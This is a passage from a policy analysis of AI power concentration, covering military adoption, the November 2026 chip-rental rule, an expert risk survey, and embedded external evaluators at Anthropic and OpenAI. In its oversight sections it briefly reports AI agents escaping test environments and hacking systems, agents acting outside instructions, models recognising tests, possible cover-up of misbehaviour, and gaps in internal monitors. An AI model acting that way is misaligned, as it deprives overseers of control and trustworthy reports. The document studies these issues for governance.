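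The theory describes changes over decades, so it may also not fit the scenarios in which AI is most dangerous, such as *AI 2027*, where changes happen over months. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI can do the adapting, a country may need fewer trained engineers and more chips, and the advantage would shift back towards the inventor.

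### Horowitz's theory of military adoption

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, uses his adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces take up an innovation and others don't. He argues that a military needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change its recruitment, training and ways of fighting. A very expensive innovation favours rich countries, while one that requires a lot of reorganisation can hurt the strongest military, whose officers have built their careers on the old methods.

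*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) uses the aircraft carrier as an example of an invention that rivals used better than its inventor. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918. Britain had the money, and its navy was the best in the world with battleships, but at first the navy saw carriers as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a floating airfield, which changed naval warfare.

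How long a first adopter stays ahead depends partly on who else wants the technology. Stealth aircraft have only military uses and are hard to copy, so they spread slowly. Railways also had military uses, but merchants wanted them everywhere, so no country could keep the advantage to itself. Horowitz thought AI could follow either pattern. Commercial AI would spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, while AI that came mainly from military research would give its first users a longer lead.

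In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply the idea of general-purpose technologies to war. They expect such technologies to affect armed forces broadly but late, and partly through the civilian economy. That favours a military that can draw on a strong AI industry at home, which the United States and China both have.

### What the American military has adopted

American forces have used AI most successfully where it fits the work they already do. Maven, Palantir's targeting system, began with computer vision, an older kind of AI that recognises objects in images. According to an official whom Steckler cites, computer vision raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. That is about 7% of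 the number they could process, so processing targets was probably no longer the main limit on the campaign.

Faster targeting didn't win the war with Iran, either. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes that the US struggled to get good strategic results from the bombing, and compares the count of targets to the count of bombs dropped on Vietnam. Faster targeting is a military advantage, but it gave the American government less power over Iran than one would expect from the number of targets.

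Autonomous drones would require much more reorganisation, and their adoption has been slow. Steckler identifies eight kinds of barrier, including weak batteries, poor data, resistant officers and a lack of factories. To show how hard the Army finds change, he notes that it took twelve years to replace a fitness test. He would keep some barriers, such as testing and human approval of strikes, because they also prevent disasters. A war with China would remove much of the bureaucracy, but the United States would still lack substitutes for Chinese drone parts.

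The Pentagon plans to bring its drone efforts together under a new command, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). The memo, dated 30 November, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Horowitz's theory implies that this is sensible if the command gives drone specialists their own budget and a route to promotion. He observed in 2018 that an Air Force dominated by fighter pilots had been hesitant about drones. But a new headquarters can order equipment more easily than it can persuade units to rely on it. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, similarly argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological, and that scarcity has pushed adversaries towards more lethal choices.

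A drone force that needs few people would also affect power inside the country, because there would be fewer soldiers who might refuse to take part in a coup.

### The November 2026 chip rule

The American government has also tried to keep other countries from catching up. Its controls once focused on shipments of advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing limits (BIS, 2026).

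*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work count as one. Those that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

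A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. Those chips would be enough to run many copies of a finished model, but training a large new one on them would be awkward.

The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each new Kimi model is two months behind the frontier at release, releasing one every year instead of every six months would raise the average lag from five months to eight. The effect could be larger, since a developer with fewer chips may also start further behind, or smaller if the government grants licences.

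If the rule works, it will lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer, which could reduce the risk from terrorists, but it will also leave American developers with fewer close rivals, which could help them become dominant. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than a Malaysian company to build a data centre in Malaysia.

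American policy has been inconsistent, so the long-term effect is hard to predict. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell the H200 to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stressed that Chinese companies' foreign branches already needed licences to receive advanced chips.

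### Followers, open weights and intensive users

Several facts count against a lasting American or corporate monopoly. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips. Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes how other Chinese laboratories built on DeepSeek's methods within months. It concludes that when nobody can monopolise the ideas, competition shifts to the infrastructure and skilled people needed to use them. This pattern fits Horowitz's railway example better than his stealth one.

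The comparison with railways is weak in one respect, because a country that had built a railway could keep running it, while a ministry that uses an American company's AI model can lose access overnight, as foreign customers did in June. Open-weight models remove this danger for anyone with enough chips to run them, but they are some months behind the best closed models.

In Anthropic's data, people in countries with low use of Claude tend to give it longer and more independent tasks. Under Ding's theory, such users add little to a poor country's power, because a few hundred programmers can't raise productivity on millions of farms. But a small, skilled group can matter much more in war or hacking.

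Cheap AI has helped Ukraine, a poorer country, fight a much larger army. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone, and a study that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, a fivefold increase at the midpoints of those ranges. The drones still need human pilots, and their strikes are not very precise.

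### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, assigning probabilities to five severity levels from negligible to catastrophic.

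The experts gave an average 18% chance that "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks (95% confidence interval 12–25%). The average fell to 11% with practical, cost-effective measures. When asked for their three greatest worries, 23.5% of the experts included this risk, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

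The 18% covers more than the chance of a dictatorship, because the category combines concentrated power with unequal benefits. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights. Since $100 billion is less than a tenth of a percent of the world economy's yearly output, an expert who expected AI to cause costly inequality, but no one to seize power, could still give a high number. Another expert could have had a worldwide authoritarian regime in mind, and the average doesn't show how much each concern contributed.

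Saeri and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and they had no record of accurate forecasting. Most (79%) came from Europe or North America. They also disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, and they had no historical frequency of power centralisation on which to base their estimates. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

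### Signs of dangerous concentration

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, since widely available AI can be harder to monitor. A high market share or a large gap in adoption is therefore a poor warning sign. A more useful sign would be whether others can still refuse, compete with or replace whoever is ahead.

| What to watch | Ordinary inequality | Dangerous concentration |
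|---|---|---|
| The leader's lead in time | A few months, and rivals keep catching up | It grows with each model, and rivals can't buy or copy the ability |
| The leader's need for people | Staff, customers and soldiers can still refuse | AI that obeys one person or group does their work |
| Dependence on the leader | Users can change supplier at a bearable cost | A government can't function if the leader withdraws its AI |
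| What the lead brings | Profit, exports and better products | Secret access to others' systems, or control of weapons |

The public evidence from 2026 looks more like ordinary competition by the first of these tests, with OpenAI and Anthropic close together and Chinese developers some months behind. This evidence could be misleading, because the most important lead is between models that nobody outside the companies can use. Developers could make that lead easier to judge by publishing the date their own staff began using each model and the date the public could.

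## Whether governments and outside evaluators can keep up

Outsiders can judge a developer's private lead only if the developer gives them access or the law requires it to. They also need staff who understand what they see, tools to test it, and the power to act on what they find. Strength in one of these areas does little to make up for weakness in another. A regulator that can ban a model but can't test it has to trust somebody else's account of the danger, as the American government may have done in June when it acted on Amazon's report about Claude Fable 5. An evaluator without legal power depends on the developer's goodwill, even if it can test the model.

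### Staff and tools

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures on AI in the American government. It draws on the lists of AI uses that federal agencies filed from 2023 to 2025, job advertisements, official memos and interviews with technologists from eight agencies. Agencies reported 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, though clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the rise. The agencies also describe their uses inconsistently, and some listed ordinary statistical software such as R. The Defense Department and certain intelligence agencies don't have to report at all.

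Most of the growth came from agencies that were already ahead:

| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses each, 2024 | Average uses each, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 staff) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Five large agencies accounted for over half of all reported AI uses in each of the three years. These figures are a poor guide to AI use in the offices that matter most for catastrophic risk. NIST, which could test new models, is part of the Commerce Department, so its AI uses count towards a large agency's total, which doesn't show how heavily NIST itself uses AI.

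The job advertisements are better evidence about expertise. Since 2016 the federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and just under 3% of the advertisements mentioned AI. The share rose to about 8% in 2024, or 318 advertisements. But Brookings counts only 160 advertisements for full-time roles requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. The government also cut its workforce in early 2025, and recent recruits were the easiest to dismiss. Nobody knows how many of the new AI specialists left, so the shortage could be worse than the advertisements suggest.

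Agencies depend on outsiders for much of their AI. Among listed systems whose builder is recorded, contractors had worked on 72% of those in full use. Agencies also keep incomplete records of their riskiest systems. More than 85% of the "high-impact" uses in operation lacked some of the safeguard information that the White House budget office requires. The definition of high impact has also narrowed. The 2024 rules covered AI that significantly influenced a decision, but the label now applies only to AI that is the principal basis for one. Since 2024, 32 uses have lost the label, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department.

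British figures are older but show a similar shortage. The National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 70% called skills a barrier (*Use of artificial intelligence in government*, 2024). Despite this slow adoption, Britain is one of the strongest countries at testing frontier models, because it put specialists into one body, the AI Security Institute.

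The European Union buys or borrows some of its expertise from outside. For example, METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. A poorer country would find it harder to copy either approach. In Tanzania, where professionals make up fewer than 5% of workers, a regulator would have to compete with banks and telephone companies for very few specialists.

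Overseers with few staff can get more done by using AI themselves. METR did this when it spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This saves labour, but it also means that an evaluator examines a company partly with that company's product. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, according to its *Updates* page. If a model did that, a copy of the same model might be a bad tool for detecting the cover-up.

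### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators used to test a model mainly just before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends heavily on the company's own controls, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model, and testing the finished product would not reveal these. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

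The British government still describes its role mainly in terms of release. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written exchange in Parliament, David Reed MP referred to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and the minister Chris Elmore answered that the AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment. Pausing a release keeps a model from customers, but it doesn't necessarily stop the developer's own staff from using it.

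In October Anthropic began giving evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Six METR staff received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, roughly equal to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

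Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of its models, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. It takes no payment from Anthropic for the work and no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Critics in the same report still see a possible conflict of interest and want stronger government regulation.

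METR has been willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

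On the same day, METR published the results of the eleven-week study. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times. The estimate comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

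METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. METR's estimate is also the best outside evidence so far for the view that the fastest adopters are pulling ahead, since it comes from people with inside access to a leading developer.

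However, readers can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The study's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, rather than only the narrow categories it had announced in October, perhaps because the study had started two months before that announcement. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

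How much a company redacts from a study seems to depend on the study's subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate without permission. Except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to METR's conclusions. Companies have a stronger reason to hide evidence about how AI speeds up research, because it is worth more to competitors. Outsiders would need that evidence to judge whether one developer is about to pull far ahead of the others.

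### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to also give outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed topic and can see only what OpenAI considers necessary for it. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

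*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

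Apollo Research will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as an essential condition. One limit, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is that Apollo can't publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

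| Evaluator and company | Team and length | What it can examine | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Information in narrow categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees |
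| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests and records | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But the ban on publishing results about internal models seriously restricts Transluce, because the public knows least about those models. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who learn most from the assessment will belong to the organisation being assessed.

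Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised. Many safety researchers say much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

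One of the assessors soon lent support to their criticism. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Although the right to explain its limits does not restore Apollo's access, the public learned about the change only because Apollo had insisted on that right.

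Access doesn't help evaluators who lack the skill to use it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made this point about Anthropic's arrangement with METR in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and added that tests should be repeatable. Tests are hard to repeat when one team has private access to a company's systems, because nobody else can run them.

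### Legal power

Anthropic's redactions to METR's report led to a dispute that shows how little a legislature can do without a specific law. In October, the House of Commons business committee opened an inquiry into AI security risks after hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. In November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company is still assessing.

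Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He pointed out that although commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, it doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is stronger, provided the committee can keep the material confidential. Still, both sides treat disclosure as Anthropic's choice.

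British ministers have for months faced questions about this dependence on goodwill. After the attack on Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the minister for AI what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the same letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his public post. When few people understand frontier AI, the same people are valuable to a government and to the companies it oversees.

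The European Commission has much more formal power. As The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), the EU's AI Act has since 2 August let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is:

the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion, which might still seem worth risking if it expected a decisive lead. Losing access to the European market would probably worry it more.

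The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) cites some lawyers who argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

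If those lawyers are right, the Commission's power would be strongest over models that many Europeans already use and weakest over a model that only its developer had adopted. That would suit Narayanan and Kapoor's original view of where harm arises, but not the one in *AI 2027*.

The United States has no comparable law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

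The proposals differ in when the government could intervene. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, but this would do little about the model's use inside the company unless the regulator also examined that use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to solving the access problem because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

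Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the earlier pace, 18 months will bring as much progress as three years did before. Congress could give the new regulator its legal powers in one vote, but the regulator would still need time to recruit specialists from the same small group that the companies and evaluators want.

### What uneven adoption hides from overseers

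A bigger budget would help with recruitment, but some difficulties come from uneven adoption itself. Officials see few advanced uses at first hand. Nearly 60% of the federal AI uses whose stage Brookings could identify were pilots or not yet in operation. An official who summarises documents with a chatbot learns something about its mistakes, but very little about a team of agents that runs experiments for days inside a developer. Agencies can survey heavy users, but getting approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act may take six to nine months, which is longer than open-weight models took on average to match closed ones in early 2026.

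Uneven monitoring also skews the reports that a regulator receives. Suppose well-monitored organisations have 80 AI incidents in a year and report half of them, while badly monitored organisations also have 80 but report only one in 20. The regulator receives 40 reports from the first group and 4 from the second. The first group has half the incidents but accounts for 91% of the reports, so the regulator may send its inspectors there. Doubling the number of inspectors who read the reports would not correct this, but random inspections of organisations that report few incidents might.

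AI agents can be badly monitored inside the companies that develop them, too. Сизов reports that since late August, cases of agents acting outside their instructions have come to light every week or two. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research needed only three weeks to find several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. A METR employee had found similar gaps at Anthropic in March. A rule that requires companies to report incidents won't reveal the ones their own monitoring misses.

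Public opinion affects how much oversight governments attempt, and most people know AI through the products they can use. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports August polls in which 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do and disagreed mostly about how far it would go from there. This counts against the obvious explanation for the gap, which is that the staff see stronger models at work.

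The survey is better evidence that Anthropic's staff and the public are planning for different futures than that the staff are right. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and the staff who answered the survey may be more enthusiastic than those who didn't. They also have a financial interest in the company's success, and Anthropic benefits if people believe its technology will be powerful. What counts as a "Nobel-level discovery" is also a matter of judgement.

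People who expect little from AI may still worry about it. In Pew Research Center polling cited by Brookings, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role, up from 37% four years earlier. Someone may want strict rules for facial recognition at airports without ever having thought about AI that improves itself. Voters could therefore push for more oversight of the uses they encounter but not of the most dangerous ones.

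### Whether evaluators can stand in for the state

Outside evaluators can provide much of the staff and tools that governments lack. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. By comparison, a federal technology fund gave $10 million to the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, though this wasn't the institute's whole budget. METR can also publish criticism without a minister's approval, and it has examined models at both leading developers.

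METR is a possible single point of failure because Anthropic, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office all work with it, so a mistake in its methods could mislead all of them at once. It is also an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and adding more organisations with different methods would reduce the danger.

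Both programmes depend on developers inviting evaluators in, and neither reaches open-weight developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai. When one company's model is enough to cause a harm, excellent access to the two most cooperative companies may do little good if a third releases something dangerous. CAISI and the AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but only after the weights are public.

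Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison holds for practical arrangements such as desks and laptops, but their positions are otherwise almost opposite. A bank examiner's findings usually stay secret and go to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can tell the public its conclusions, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything, and the authorities may see no more of the evidence than the public does.

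Governments could combine the two arrangements fairly cheaply. A law could require developers to admit qualified evaluators and send the unredacted reports to a body such as the AI Security Institute, which already handles companies' secrets. A company could then no longer end the scrutiny by narrowing a pilot. The state would still need some experts of its own to understand the reports and notice when an evaluator had become too close to the developer, but far fewer than if it did all the testing itself.
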